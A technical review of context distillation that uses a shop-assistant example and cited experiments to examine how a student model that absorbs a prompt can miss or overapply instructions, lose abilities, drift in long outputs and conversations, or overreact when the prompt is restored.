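Suppose the shop's instructions include this line: "If a customer asks about the K20 kettle, tell them to stop using it, because we have recalled it." Suppose every training message about the K20 is a complaint in English about smoke. The student could then go wrong on new messages in three ways.

| Mistake | New message | Prompted teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
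| Missed instruction | Asks in French whether the K20 can go in the dishwasher | Mentions the recall | Discusses only the dishwasher |
| Overapplied instruction | Complains of smoke from a toaster | Treats it as an ordinary fault | Announces a recall of the toaster |
| Lost ability | Asks for the total of an order with a 15% discount | Gives the right total | Gives a wrong total |

Each mistake needs its own test. To find missed instructions, the shop needs messages about the K20 that differ from those in training. To find overapplied ones, it needs messages that resemble the K20 training messages but concern something else. Ordinary benchmarks can find only lost abilities, because their questions have nothing to do with kettles. A student could keep its score on all of them and still wrongly tell toaster owners about a recall.

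### Tests of lost ability

Most published tests on new inputs check only for lost ability. *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* uses IFEval, a benchmark of instructions about the form of an answer. The distilled lessons covered maths and two text games, so IFEval was unlike anything in the training data.

| Distilled lessons and model | IFEval before training | Off-policy student | OPCD student |
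|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, random lessons, Qwen3-8B | 81.3 | 81.2 | 81.7 |
| Maths, best lessons, Qwen3-8B | 81.3 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| Frozen Lake, random lessons, Qwen3-1.7B | 67.3 | 65.1 | 67.1 |
| Frozen Lake, best lessons, Qwen3-1.7B | 67.3 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| Sokoban, best lessons, Qwen3-4B | 82.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |

Neither method lowered scores much. OPCD students scored higher than off-policy students in every row, but usually by very little. The clearest difference is 2.0 points on Frozen Lake with random lessons, where each method's scores varied by only about 0.5 points across three sets of lessons.

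The researchers also distilled the safety prompt and tracked the student's accuracy on medical questions. The OPCD student stayed close to its initial accuracy and finished about 4 points above the off-policy student, a difference of 20 questions out of 500. In this experiment the teacher had 7 billion parameters and the student 3 billion, so the student was copying a stronger model as well as a prompt.

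Bhargava and colleagues baked worked examples into six models, using a different benchmark for each, and tested every model on all six benchmarks. Accuracy on unrelated benchmarks fell by at most 3.4%. However, the prompts in these tests included worked examples for the benchmark being tested, so a model baked with maths examples read science examples before it answered science questions. Those examples show the expected reasoning and answer format, and accuracy might have fallen further without them.

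Wang, Chen and colleagues reported a less reassuring result in June 2026. They distilled a medical system prompt into Llama-3.1-8B with on-policy training and measured how accurately the model classified harmful texts during training. Accuracy fell substantially as training continued. It stayed markedly higher when they added a loss term that keeps the student's responses similar whether or not the prompt is present, and the student still did well on the medical questions. The result comes from one model and one training run, and the paper plots the decline without stating its size.

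This is consistent with the Microsoft result that on-policy training preserves more ability than off-policy training, because Wang, Chen and colleagues trained no off-policy student, which might have lost even more. They also trained for 100 steps, whereas the Microsoft researchers stopped at 50. On-policy training also sharply lowered the IFEval score in the chemistry experiment by Talaei and colleagues. Training on student-written responses may reduce forgetting, but it clearly doesn't prevent it.

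### The wrong baseline for fidelity

The IFEval table compares the student with the model before training, which is the right comparison for an operator who wants to keep the model's general abilities. The table doesn't measure the fidelity gap, because a prompt can also change how well the teacher does on unrelated tasks.

Some contexts make a model worse. The Microsoft researchers found that putting raw solutions to earlier problems in front of new maths problems lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 75.1% to 70.5%. A page of advice about Frozen Lake might likewise distract a model from an IFEval question. If it lowered the teacher's IFEval score to 65, the off-policy student, at 65.1, would match the teacher more closely than the OPCD student, at 67.1, which would not have copied the distraction. The paper doesn't report the teacher's IFEval score, so we can tell which student kept more ability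 but not which one copied the teacher more faithfully.

The same problem affects the cross-benchmark test of the baked models. Bhargava and colleagues expected some loss because a baked prompt acts as a distractor on other tasks. Running the original model with both sets of worked examples in its prompt would show how much of the 3.4% the prompt itself would have caused.

Few operators would want their student to copy the teacher's distraction, but the shop still needs to know whether the teacher has the same weakness. If it does, the shop should rewrite the prompt; otherwise, it should change the training.

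The changed-fact experiment by Snell and colleagues tested both the prompted teacher and the student on questions outside the instruction's scope. On unrelated facts, the teacher scored 22 points below the original model and the student scored 32 points below it, so distillation accounted for 10 points of the student's drop.

### Missed and overapplied instructions

In that experiment, the student did at least as well as the teacher on reworded questions about the new fact, so its extra errors came from applying the fact where it didn't belong rather than from missing it.

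Results for baked-in news items are similarly mixed, though the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Bhargava and colleagues baked in one sentence about Typhoon Shanshan bringing torrential rain and fierce winds to Japan as of 27 August 2024. They then asked the model, without mentioning the storm, whether someone in Japan could sensibly go out without an umbrella the next day. The model mentioned the typhoon and advised taking an umbrella or staying indoors.

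When Bhargava and colleagues asked when and where the typhoon had occurred, the model replied that it had made landfall on 27 August. There is nothing about landfall in the baked sentence. The prompted model might also have mentioned landfall, but its answers to these questions aren't in the paper. In preliminary tests, they also noticed that models were more likely to bring up recently baked news without being asked, which is a form of overapplication, but they give no figures.

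Their test about Pavel Durov did include the prompted model, and some of its questions, such as the one about Elon Musk, resembled questions about the news but were ones the news didn't apply to. But the paper reports only overall accuracy, so a model that hadn't learned the news could get the same score as one that applied it to the wrong person.

Experiments with personas show how much the choice of test questions can matter. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, and five typical people from past eras. In one condition, they gave the model a detailed description of the character. In another, they also fine-tuned it on 300 questions with in-character answers.

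A judge model checked the answers to five questions about the character's identity, such as name and birthplace. It also rated how well the answers to five open-ended questions suited the character, on a scale from 0 to 100. One of these questions was what the character would do as ruler of the world.

| Method | Correct identity | Worldview rating |
|---|---|---|
| Description in the prompt | 100% | 59.0 |
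| Fine-tuning, with the description in the prompt | 98.4% | 86.8 |

The two models behave almost identically when asked about identity, but their worldview ratings differ by nearly 28 points, a gap that a test of identity alone would miss. If the first model were the teacher and the second its distilled student, the student would be overapplying the persona, even if users preferred the result.

This was not context distillation, because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the training answers and the description stayed in the prompt during testing. The fine-tuned model was imitating Claude's version of Darwin, not the prompted Llama's, so the 28 points don't measure how faithfully a distilled model copies the prompted one. They do show that agreement on direct questions is weak evidence of agreement on open-ended ones.

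Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model would reason from a character's beliefs. The model first stated something the character would have believed, such as that a substance called the aether carries light waves, and then answered a question that depended on the claim. The fine-tuned Llama reasoned from the claim 34.5% of the time. The rate was 70.1% with a different recipe, which trained the model to prefer in-character responses that another model had written from a short statement of the character's values, and then fine-tuned it on the character's reflections about itself. The recipes differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to any one difference. But a model can evidently play a character well in conversation and still fail to apply the character's beliefs when a question requires them.

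A student may also learn the subject of a conditional behaviour more easily than the condition. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that distilled students revealed the topic of a teacher's unusual habit more reliably than its exact trigger. However, their teachers had acquired the habits through fine-tuning, and the finding concerns the students' descriptions of themselves, not their actions. A student of the shop's assistant with the same weakness would link the recall to kettles, but not specifically to the K20.

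### Which inputs to train on

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Count*, studied how the choice of training questions affects on-policy distillation. Each teacher was either a larger model or a further-trained version of the student, so the numbers may not carry over to a prompted teacher. The experiments still show that the same training method can succeed or fail depending on its inputs.

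On-policy training can work with very few questions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student trained on a single maths question scored 44.7 on competition problems, compared with 46.8 for one trained on 3,840 questions. Each student wrote 3,840 responses in total. With another student and teacher, four questions from one collection led to the same score as 3,840 from a different collection. Even one question can be useful because the student keeps writing new responses to it, and so trains on many different prefixes.

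However, the result depends heavily on the choice of question. Students that each trained on one of several selected programming questions scored between 50.0 and 61.4 on programming tests. The student scored 53.3 before training, so training on some questions made it worse.

Scores also differed between larger sets of problems. With a 30-billion-parameter teacher, training on 48 difficult maths problems led to a score of 42.8 on competition maths, while training on 48 grade-school problems led to 31.1. Responses to the grade-school problems were much shorter, so the teacher had less text to score. But when Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained on the grade-school problems for long enough to match the amount of text, the student still scored 11 points lower.

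The best questions also depended on the teacher. The next table gives competition maths scores for the same Qwen3 student with two teachers, each made by training that student with reinforcement learning.

| Teacher | 48 maths questions | 48 programming questions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained further on maths | 46.5 | 30.9 |
| Trained further on programming | 24.8 | 34.1 |

With the programming teacher, training on programming questions led to a better maths score than training on maths questions. How well a set of inputs works therefore depends on the teacher. In context distillation, changing the prompt changes the teacher, so messages that work well for one set of shop instructions may work badly for another.

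Wang, Lyu and colleagues also measured the KL gap between the teacher's and student's probabilities on new inputs. They used the same maths text before and after training with the 30-billion-parameter teacher. Training on difficult maths problems reduced the gap by 11.2%, while training on grade-school problems increased it by 13.6%. Training on programming questions reduced the gap by only 1.1% on maths but by 42.3% on programming.

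The student that practised on grade-school problems had moved partly in the right direction. The cosine between the change in its log-probabilities and the teacher's direction was 0.318. A positive cosine doesn't guarantee that the student gets closer, as ordinary geometry shows. If $d$ is the change needed to reach the teacher and $s$ the change the student made, the squared distance that remains is

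$$\|d - s\|^2 = \|d\|^2 - 2\cos\theta\,\|d\|\,\|s\| + \|s\|^2$$

This is smaller than the original $\|d\|^2$ only if $\|s\| < 2\cos\theta\,\|d\|$. With a cosine of 0.318, the student ends up further away than before if its change is more than about 64% as long as the required one. The same can happen with KL, although KL is not a squared distance. A student can therefore learn something from its teacher and still become a worse copy of it on new inputs.

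One experiment also shows why a single benchmark isn't enough to measure retained ability. IFBench and IFEval both test instruction following, but training a student on 48 questions about following instructions raised its IFBench score from 30.4 to 42.6 and lowered its IFEval score from 83.7 to 78.4. The teacher scored 40.0 on IFBench and 86.0 on IFEval, so the student ended up above the teacher on IFBench and further below it on IFEval than before training.

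Further training on better inputs can make up for earlier training on poor ones. Wang, Lyu and colleagues trained a student for 15 updates on grade-school problems, then for another 15 on either the same problems or the difficult ones. Switching to the difficult problems raised the average over four tests by 8.0 points compared with staying on the easy ones, and brought the student close to one trained on difficult problems from the start. If the shop finds that its student gets questions in French wrong, it can probably add French messages and continue training.

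Choosing questions carefully from a given collection did not consistently beat drawing them at random. That finding probably does not extend to conditional instructions. A teacher better at maths can correct the student on almost any maths problem, but the K20 rule affects only messages about the K20. If one customer in a hundred asks about the K20, a random set of 48 messages has a 62% chance of containing no question about it.

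The shop should therefore add such messages in several languages and about more than smoke. It should also add near misses, because they teach the student where the rule stops, even though the teacher's replies to them are ordinary. In Snell and colleagues' experiment with numbered tasks, the student was misled because its training examples lacked such contrasts. The same lack probably explains why the *Doc-to-LoRA* hypernetwork did badly on unrelated questions.

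### When a useful context is hard to absorb

Even with good inputs, the student may be unable to absorb what the context contributes. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this with an image generator in *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*. An agent used skills it had written down from earlier tasks to turn each user's request into a more effective prompt. The teacher received the request and the agent's prompt, while the student received only the request. The student generated an image step by step from random noise, and training reduced the squared difference between its prediction and the teacher's at each step.

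The last column gives a rough estimate, based on their results, of how much of the agent's benefit the student kept. This is gap recovered, with the agent's score in place of the teacher's.

| Benchmark | Request only, before training | Full agent | Student | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (composition) | 78.2 | 87.6 | 81.3 | 33% |
| GenEval2 (composition) | 78.1 | 88.8 | 82.2 | 38% |
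| WISE (world knowledge) | 42.9 | 81.4 | 50.0 | 19% |
| R2I-Bench (reasoning) | 42.9 | 69.4 | 46.8 | 15% |

The student recovered smaller shares of the agent's gains on WISE and R2I-Bench, the two benchmarks where the agent helped most. One likely reason is that the agent's prompts for knowledge and reasoning tasks contained answers the generator could not have worked out from the request. The agent also checked its images and retried when they fell short. A prompt can't pass on that benefit, so the true teacher's scores may have been lower than the agent's.

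Wang, Liu and colleagues then tried to select better contexts by keeping only the prompts whose images passed more of the agent's own checks than an image made directly from the request. The student's average score barely changed, from 65.09 to 65.14. When they made the agent's prompts more varied, the average fell to 64.42. They concluded that a prompt that helps more during generation is not necessarily easier for the student to absorb.

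The evidence for that conclusion is modest because filtering also removed 40% of the training examples. On GenEval, the student scored higher with 43 filtered examples than with all 276 (83.0 vs. 81.3). On WISE, it scored lower with 319 than with all 490 (47.7 vs. 50.0). Better contexts may have helped while the smaller training set hurt. A fair test would compare filtered and unfiltered sets of the same size.

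They also tested the students on a separate image benchmark held out of training. Students trained on GenEval or GenEval2 requests improved from 77.5 to about 81.5 at rendering colours and from 32.3 to 36 or 37 at placing objects. Students trained on WISE or R2I-Bench requests hardly changed on either. So the improvements carried over to new requests of a similar kind. These scores again cover only the original generator and the students, so they do not show how close the students came to a generator given the agent's prompts.

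## Long responses and long conversations

Even on familiar inputs, the gap between student and teacher can grow with the length of the response, because each token adds a small difference. These differences add up according to the chain rule, so a student that looks nearly perfect at each token can still differ clearly from its teacher over a whole response.

### How small differences add up

An average forward KL of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 5 nats over a 500-token response. Pinsker's inequality limits how much the probability of any event can differ, but a total of 5 nats is too large for it to give a useful limit. An average of 0.0001 nats per token adds up to 0.05 nats, so no event's probability can differ by more than $\sqrt{0.05/2} \approx 0.16$. The table gives the total KL and, in brackets, the largest possible difference in any event's probability.

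| Average KL per token | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 nats | 1 nat (0.71) | 5 nats (no limit) | 200 nats (no limit) |
| 0.0001 nats | 0.01 nats (0.07) | 0.05 nats (0.16) | 2 nats (no limit) |
| 0.000001 nats | 0.0001 nats (0.007) | 0.0005 nats (0.016) | 0.02 nats (0.10) |

A large total KL doesn't always matter to users. Suppose every position in a 500-token reply allowed either of two equivalent words, and the teacher picked the first word 50% of the time and the student 57%. The KL is then about 0.01 nats per token, or 5 nats over the whole reply. The student would use the first word more than 267 times in 94% of its replies, and the teacher in only 6%. A program could usually tell the two models apart from a single reply, but no customer would notice. The same 5 nats could come from a few positions where the student leaves out the product recall, so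 the shop has to check directly whether long replies still mention it.

### When the student's own prefixes matter

The usual argument about exposure bias starts with a student that makes a mistake at, say, 0.1% of the tokens when it continues the teacher's text. That is half a mistake on average over 500 tokens. But when the student writes alone, 39% of its responses contain at least one mistake. In the worst case, every token after the first mistake is also wrong, which makes the average about 107 bad tokens per response. For small error rates, this worst-case average grows with the square of the length.

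Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that this argument can be too pessimistic. They studied imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions, and compared whole sequences of actions instead of counting errors step by step. In the example, 39% of the responses go wrong, and that share stays the same however badly those responses continue. If only the correctness of the final answer counts, the student can lose at most 39 percentage points of accuracy.

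The same reasoning applies to KL. Suppose the shop's student gives the return period as 13 days in 1% of its replies and the teacher in 0.1%, and the total forward KL on the teacher's responses is 0.01 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event differs by at most about 7 percentage points between the two models, whatever the student writes after "13". A small total on the teacher's prefixes therefore limits how much the models' outputs can differ. The student's behaviour on its own prefixes matters more when that total is not small, which is more likely in a long response.

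Foster and colleagues also showed when a learner can expect a small total. If it trains on $n$ complete demonstrations with the loss that ordinary fine-tuning uses, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidate models, and $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's whole sequences, which never exceeds the KL. The formula doesn't include the length of a demonstration. Length can still affect $|\Pi|$ if the learner has separate parameters for each step, but a language model uses the same weights at every token. For learners that share weights across steps, Foster and colleagues proved that asking the expert about the learner's own steps brings no general improvement. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not make imitation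 worse. The results for text generation were similar but less clear.

The proof assumes that one of the candidate models matches the expert exactly. The patching experiments with Gemma suggest that this assumption is doubtful in context distillation. If none does, some KL remains at many tokens no matter how many responses the student trains on, and the total grows with response length. Foster and colleagues warn that their result may not account for such a mismatch. The case for on-policy training is therefore strongest when responses are long and the prompt is hard for the student to absorb.

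### Models that reason at length

On-policy training doesn't guarantee good long responses either. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) tested it on thinking models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. The student received a maths problem and wrote a response. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, received the same problem with a full solution and scored the response token by token. Training used 15,000 problems and cut off every response at 4,096 tokens.

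For the main test, the models could write up to 38,912 tokens. They answered each of 90 competition problems 16 times. The table gives their average accuracy, with the trained models' scores averaged over three training runs.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 72.0% | 68.1% |
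| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 61.2% | 59.8% |

All fifteen training runs lowered the score, although the drop for OLMo is small enough to be chance. But with a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the trained models did as well as the originals or better. A model that runs out of tokens before answering gets no credit, so shorter reasoning helps when the limit is low. With limits of 32,000 tokens or more, the advantage shrank or reversed. At the highest limit, the average response fell from 19,395 tokens to 15,391, a drop of about 21%.

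The training cutoff alone doesn't explain the harm from including the solution in the teacher's prompt. Because the cutoff of 4,096 tokens covers only about a fifth of an average response, Kaur and colleagues tested its role by training the 1.7-billion-parameter student with a larger teacher and the same cutoff. The student's accuracy rose from 37.2% to 39.2% when the teacher saw only the problem, and fell to 35.0% when the teacher also saw the solution. The rise could be chance, but the gap between the two trained students is too large for that. Kaur and colleagues didn't have the computing power to train on full-length responses, so the cutoff may still have made the harm worse.

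The results also depended on how much information the teacher's prompt contained. When the teacher saw the full solution rather than only the final answer, the student gained more at short limits but lost more at long ones. With only the final answer, the student stayed closer to the original model in both accuracy and length at long limits.

To look for a mechanism, Kaur and colleagues counted "forks", positions where the teacher's most probable token has a probability below 0.25, so that several continuations are plausible. In a thinking model's responses, the median share of positions that were forks was about 8.3% when the teacher was given only the problem and 3.5% when it was also given the full solution. For a model that doesn't reason at length, the share stayed near 6%. However, the researchers scored up to 3,072 tokens of each response without the solution but only 1,536 with it,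 so they may have compared different stages of the reasoning.

A teacher that knows the solution also penalizes reconsideration. In one response that reached the correct answer, the student began to reconsider with the word "but", and the teacher gave that word about three millionths of the probability the student gave it. After training, words for checking, such as "verify", fell from 1.63 to 1.35 per 1,000 tokens. The rates of words for backtracking and for doubt fell by less than 5%, so responses contained fewer of them mainly because the responses were shorter. Kaur and colleagues say they have not shown that the loss of branching points caused the loss of accuracy.

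### Why a solution differs from an instruction

A teacher that is given the solution to each problem can go straight to the answer. If the student learns to do the same without the solution, it will be guessing. A fixed instruction avoids this because it is the same for every problem, so the student doesn't have to guess it.

Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, measured how such information changes a model's writing. They gave a 7-billion-parameter thinking model 100 maths problems that it could solve only some of the time, and counted its uses of ten words that often express uncertainty, such as "wait" and "maybe".

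| Shown with the problem | Correct | Average tokens | Uncertainty words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| Solution without its reasoning | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| Response written with the full solution in view | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 |
| Full solution with its reasoning | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

They then fine-tuned one copy of the model on 800 correct responses from the first row and another on 800 from the last. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the original model scored 54.8%. The model trained on its unaided responses scored 51.0%, and the one trained on responses written with the solution in view scored 20.2%. On MATH500, an easier set of problems, the three scores were 92.2%, 90.9% and 65.5%.

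This training was off-policy, so the damage isn't limited to on-policy methods. Kim and colleagues blame the loss of expressed uncertainty, because they think expressing uncertainty helps a model notice and correct its errors. But one set of responses was also about six times as long as the other, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the uncertainty words from that of shorter reasoning in general.

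Thinking models have done better with a fixed context. In their maths experiments, Wang and colleagues distilled general advice, such as to identify the type of problem first, into two Qwen3 models in thinking mode, with up to 16,384 tokens per response. Without the advice in the prompt, both models were slightly more accurate after training than before. However, the length limit was well below the lengths at which Kaur and colleagues saw the clearest losses.

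Training with a fixed instruction can still shorten reasoning if the instruction is to be concise. Kaur and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a teacher that was told to solve the problem concisely but wasn't shown a solution. The student's responses became shorter, and its accuracy rose at short length limits but stayed below the original model's at long ones. The student may still copy the instructed teacher quite faithfully, since the instruction might lower the teacher's accuracy in the same way. The comparison doesn't include the instructed teacher's scores, so we don't know how closely the student matches it.

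### Conversations in which the prompt fades

The prompted teacher can itself change over a long conversation. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tests for this by having two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. At each round, the researchers replace the latest message to one copy with a test question and score the answer from 0 to 1 by how well it follows that copy's prompt. For instance, if the prompt is "Always reply in French", a language detector scores the answer. The test uses 100 prompts, covering languages, characters, answer formats, memorised facts and multiple-choice answers.

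Li and colleagues ran 200 of these conversations with LLaMA2-chat-70B. As the conversation went on, the chatbot followed its own prompt less and less and gradually took on the instruction that its partner was following. Li and colleagues suspected that the attention layers give the system prompt less weight as a conversation grows. In a smaller model from the same family, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost constant within a turn. A long conversation may therefore weaken a prompt's effect in a way that one long reply does not. Li and colleagues observed that attention to the prompt and adherence to it declined together, but they did not show that one causes the other. The models are also old, and newer ones may follow their prompts better.

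Bhargava and colleagues used this test to compare prompting with baking. The prompted model followed its instructions less closely as the dialogue went on, while the baked model's adherence stayed nearly constant and was stronger than the prompted model's. A plausible reason is that the baked model stores the instruction in weights it uses at every token, so it doesn't depend on attending to a prompt.

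Whether the baked model is better or less faithful depends on the target. Suppose the instruction is to reply in French, and the prompted teacher scores 0.9 in the first round and 0.6 in the eighth, while the student scores 0.9 in both. The difference of 0.3 in the eighth round is an error if the target is the teacher's behaviour, and an improvement if the target is what the prompt's author wanted. Bhargava and colleagues take the second view and call such departures from the prompted model desirable, although by the definition of the fidelity gap they make the student a less faithful copy.

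The students' training helps explain the difference. Prompt Baking trains the student on the teacher's responses to single questions, before the teacher has started to drift. The eighth round of a dialogue is unlike this training data, and the student seems to keep behaving as it did in the first round. Training on complete conversations would teach the student to drift as well, because the teacher's later responses would be part of the data.

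Following an instruction steadily can also be a fault. If a customer explains in the sixth message that a colleague needs the answer in English, the teacher might switch while the student continues in French, and the test by Li and colleagues would score the student higher. The baked instruction's extra strength is another departure from the teacher, and a student told to be courteous might gush.

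A developer who wants a distilled model to behave consistently throughout a long conversation can first make the teacher do so. One remedy Li and colleagues tested is repeating the system prompt before each user message. If this keeps the teacher consistent, the developer can distill it on whole conversations, and a faithful copy will also do what the prompt's author intended.

### Longer answers and larger students

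Response length may also affect what happens when the original context is put back in the prompt. Wang and colleagues used the same 8-billion-parameter teacher to train Qwen3 students with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to classify harmful texts. The students' answers averaged 80, 88 and 97 tokens respectively. The larger students also had higher harm rates, meaning that putting the context back turned more of their correct answers into wrong ones. Wang and colleagues conjecture that small differences between a student's behaviour with and without the context accumulate over more tokens in longer answers, but they leave testing this to future work.

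The evidence for the conjecture is thin. It comes from three students, each trained once, and model size changed along with answer length. If the KL per token stayed the same, going from 80 to 97 tokens would raise the total KL by only 21% and Pinsker's bound by 10%. In the same paper's maths experiments, where the answers were much longer, the larger of the two students had the lower harm rate. Comparing one student's short and long answers to equally difficult questions would be a better test, because it would hold model size constant.

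## What happens when the original prompt is put back

A distilled student might be given its original prompt again, for example when a platform adds the same system prompt to every request or a user pastes the instructions into a long conversation as a reminder. If the student has learned the prompt's effects, adding the prompt back should change its behavior little.

The usual training doesn't guarantee this, because its loss measures only the student's behaviour without the context. The same weights also produce the behaviour with the context, $p_S(y \mid c,x)$, so training changes that too, but the loss doesn't constrain how.

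A faithful student responds to any input as the original model would respond to the prompt followed by that input. If the input begins with the prompt, the student should therefore respond as the original model would with the prompt written twice. Neither of the two main studies reports this strict baseline. Repeating a prompt probably makes little difference to most models, so a faithful student should behave about the same with the prompt as without it.

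### A double dose

The patch formula used by Goldwaser and colleagues shows how a student could overreact. The patch $\Delta W$ makes a block treat the vector $z$, computed without the context, as if it were $z_C$, computed with it. If the context comes back, the patched block receives $z_C$ and produces

$$(W+\Delta W)\,z_C = W z_C + \frac{z^\top z_C}{\|z\|^2}\,W(z_C - z)$$

When the two vectors are similar, the fraction is close to 1, and the context's effect, $W(z_C - z)$, is applied about twice. A trained student is more complicated than one patch, but the same thing could happen to it.

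If putting the prompt back doubles its effect, the result can be better or worse. Suppose a prompt to be sad adds 2 to the log-odds of a gloomy reply, which start at 0. The probability of a gloomy reply is 50% without the prompt, 88% with its effect applied once and 98% with it applied twice, so the model would score higher on a test of sadness. Now suppose a prompt makes a model more willing to call a text hateful, again adding 2 to the log-odds. If the log-odds start at −3 for a harmless text, the probability of wrongly calling it hateful is 27% with the effect applied once and 73% with it applied twice.

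### Re-prompting a baked model

Bhargava and colleagues found mostly improvements. When they put instructions such as "always sad" back in front of the baked models, the models often followed them considerably better. Putting worked examples back also raised scores on some benchmarks. On GSM8K, the re-prompted model scored 1.4 points above the 79.6% that Meta had published for the same examples and setup, a difference of about 18 of the benchmark's 1,319 questions. On ASDiv it scored 80.2%, a gain of 0.7 points. These figures are averages over three training runs, but the gains are small, and the researchers claim them for only some of the six benchmarks.

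If prompting a baked model strengthens the prompt's effect, one can bake the stronger behaviour in and repeat. Bhargava and colleagues took this to its limit by updating the teacher after every gradient step, a method they call Prompt Pursuit. Its loss is

$$L(\theta) = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\bar\theta}(y \mid c,x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y \mid x)\big)$$

where $\bar\theta$ stands for the current weights, treated as constants when computing the gradient. The model without the prompt keeps chasing the same model with the prompt, and each step can move the target further.

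Prompt Pursuit reportedly achieves accuracy 15 to 40% above the original prompted model on instruction-following tasks, in results described as preliminary. Its loss is zero for any model that behaves the same with and without the prompt, even if that model no longer resembles the original teacher. The method is therefore suited to strengthening an instruction rather than copying the prompted model. It also uses a moving teacher, which made training worse and sometimes unstable in the Microsoft researchers' on-policy experiments.

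### Fourteen settings with the context restored

In June 2026, Wang, Chen and colleagues gave the students from their on-policy experiments the original context again and compared their scores with and without it. They did this in twelve settings where student and teacher started as the same model, and in two where Qwen3-4B, with advice on the game in its prompt, taught Qwen3-1.7B to play Sokoban or Frozen Lake.

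Their main measure is the harm rate, the share of the student's correct answers without the context that become wrong when the context returns:

$$\text{harm} = P(\text{wrong with } c \mid \text{right without } c)$$

| Task and student | Untrained model, with context | Student, without | Student, with | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.2 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 10.8 |
| Medical, Llama-3.2-3B | 73.2 | 74.8 | 65.3 | 15.7 |
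| Medical, Qwen2.5-7B | 61.4 | 58.9 | 63.8 | 11.8 |
| Medical, Qwen3-8B | 71.4 | 69.3 | 70.4 | 3.7 |
| Safety, Llama-3.1-8B | 77.5 | 75.3 | 74.2 | 7.5 |
| Safety, Llama-3.2-3B | 74.1 | 73.8 | 77.5 | 4.8 |
| Safety, Qwen2.5-7B | 75.7 | 73.3 | 72.2 | 7.4 |
| Safety, Qwen3-8B | 79.9 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 5.5 |
| Sokoban, Qwen3-4B | 43.0 | 51.8 | 40.6 | 22.1 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-4B | 75.8 | 63.8 | 52.6 | 41.2 |
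| Sokoban, Qwen3-1.7B | 27.3 | 51.0 | 32.8 | 35.7 |
| Frozen Lake, Qwen3-1.7B | 10.9 | 73.4 | 86.5 | 5.6 |
| Maths, Qwen3-1.7B | 63.4 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 15.9 |
| Maths, Qwen3-8B | 78.9 | 77.4 | 78.4 | 7.1 |

Wang, Chen and colleagues sort the fourteen settings into three regimes. In Regime A, which covers eight of them, putting the context back lowers accuracy and the harm rate is high. In Regime B, the context still helps, which they take as a sign of incomplete learning. In Regime C, the accuracy gap is small and the context does little harm. The table shows nine drops in accuracy, but two are only 0.1 and 0.3 points.

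The clearest case is Llama-3.2-3B on the medical questions. Putting the prompt back changed about 58 of the 500 answers from right to wrong and 11 from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 9.5 points. Decoding was greedy, so random sampling caused none of these changes.

The highest harm rate, 41.2% in Frozen Lake, is harder to interpret. Each game had one random attempt with the context and one without, so a student may win one and lose the other by luck. If the two sets of results had been unrelated, the harm rate would have been 47.4%, the share of games lost with the context. A fair baseline would be the harm rate between two attempts that both lack the context. The fall in the win rate from 63.8% to 52.6% is better evidence of damage, although it comes from only 128 games.

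The regimes don't directly measure how much of the context the student learned. Qwen3-8B showed little harm on the medical questions, but its system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant", so there was almost nothing to learn from it. A student can also improve without learning the information in its context. In maths experiments with Qwen3 models, *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* reports substantial gains even when the teacher's context contained solutions to other problems. In some settings, these shuffled solutions worked better than the correct ones.

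### No-Context Anchoring

Wang, Chen and colleagues propose an addition to the loss that makes the student respond the same way with and without the context. They call it No-Context Anchoring, and each training step works as follows:

1. The student writes a response without the context.
2. The usual reverse KL compares the student's probabilities without the context to the teacher's with it.
3. The student also reads the same response with the context in its prompt, and a second term compares its two sets of probabilities.
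4. The weighted sum of the two terms determines the update.

The full loss is

$$L = \mathrm{KL}\big(p_S(y \mid x)\,\|\,p_T(y \mid c,x)\big) + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{sg}[p_S(y \mid x)]\,\|\,p_S(y \mid c,x)\big)$$

with $\beta = 0.5$ in most settings. The symbol sg means stop-gradient, which treats the probabilities inside the brackets as constants. The second term therefore pulls the student's behaviour with the context towards its behaviour without it, and not the other way round. This is the reverse of Prompt Pursuit. It also resembles "negative prompting", an idea that Bhargava and colleagues left for future work, in which a prompted model learns to act like an unprompted one.

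The new term is a forward KL from the student's context-free distribution, so it can reuse the responses the student has already written. It adds one forward pass per step. By Pinsker's inequality, it also limits how much restoring the context can change the probability of a correct answer.

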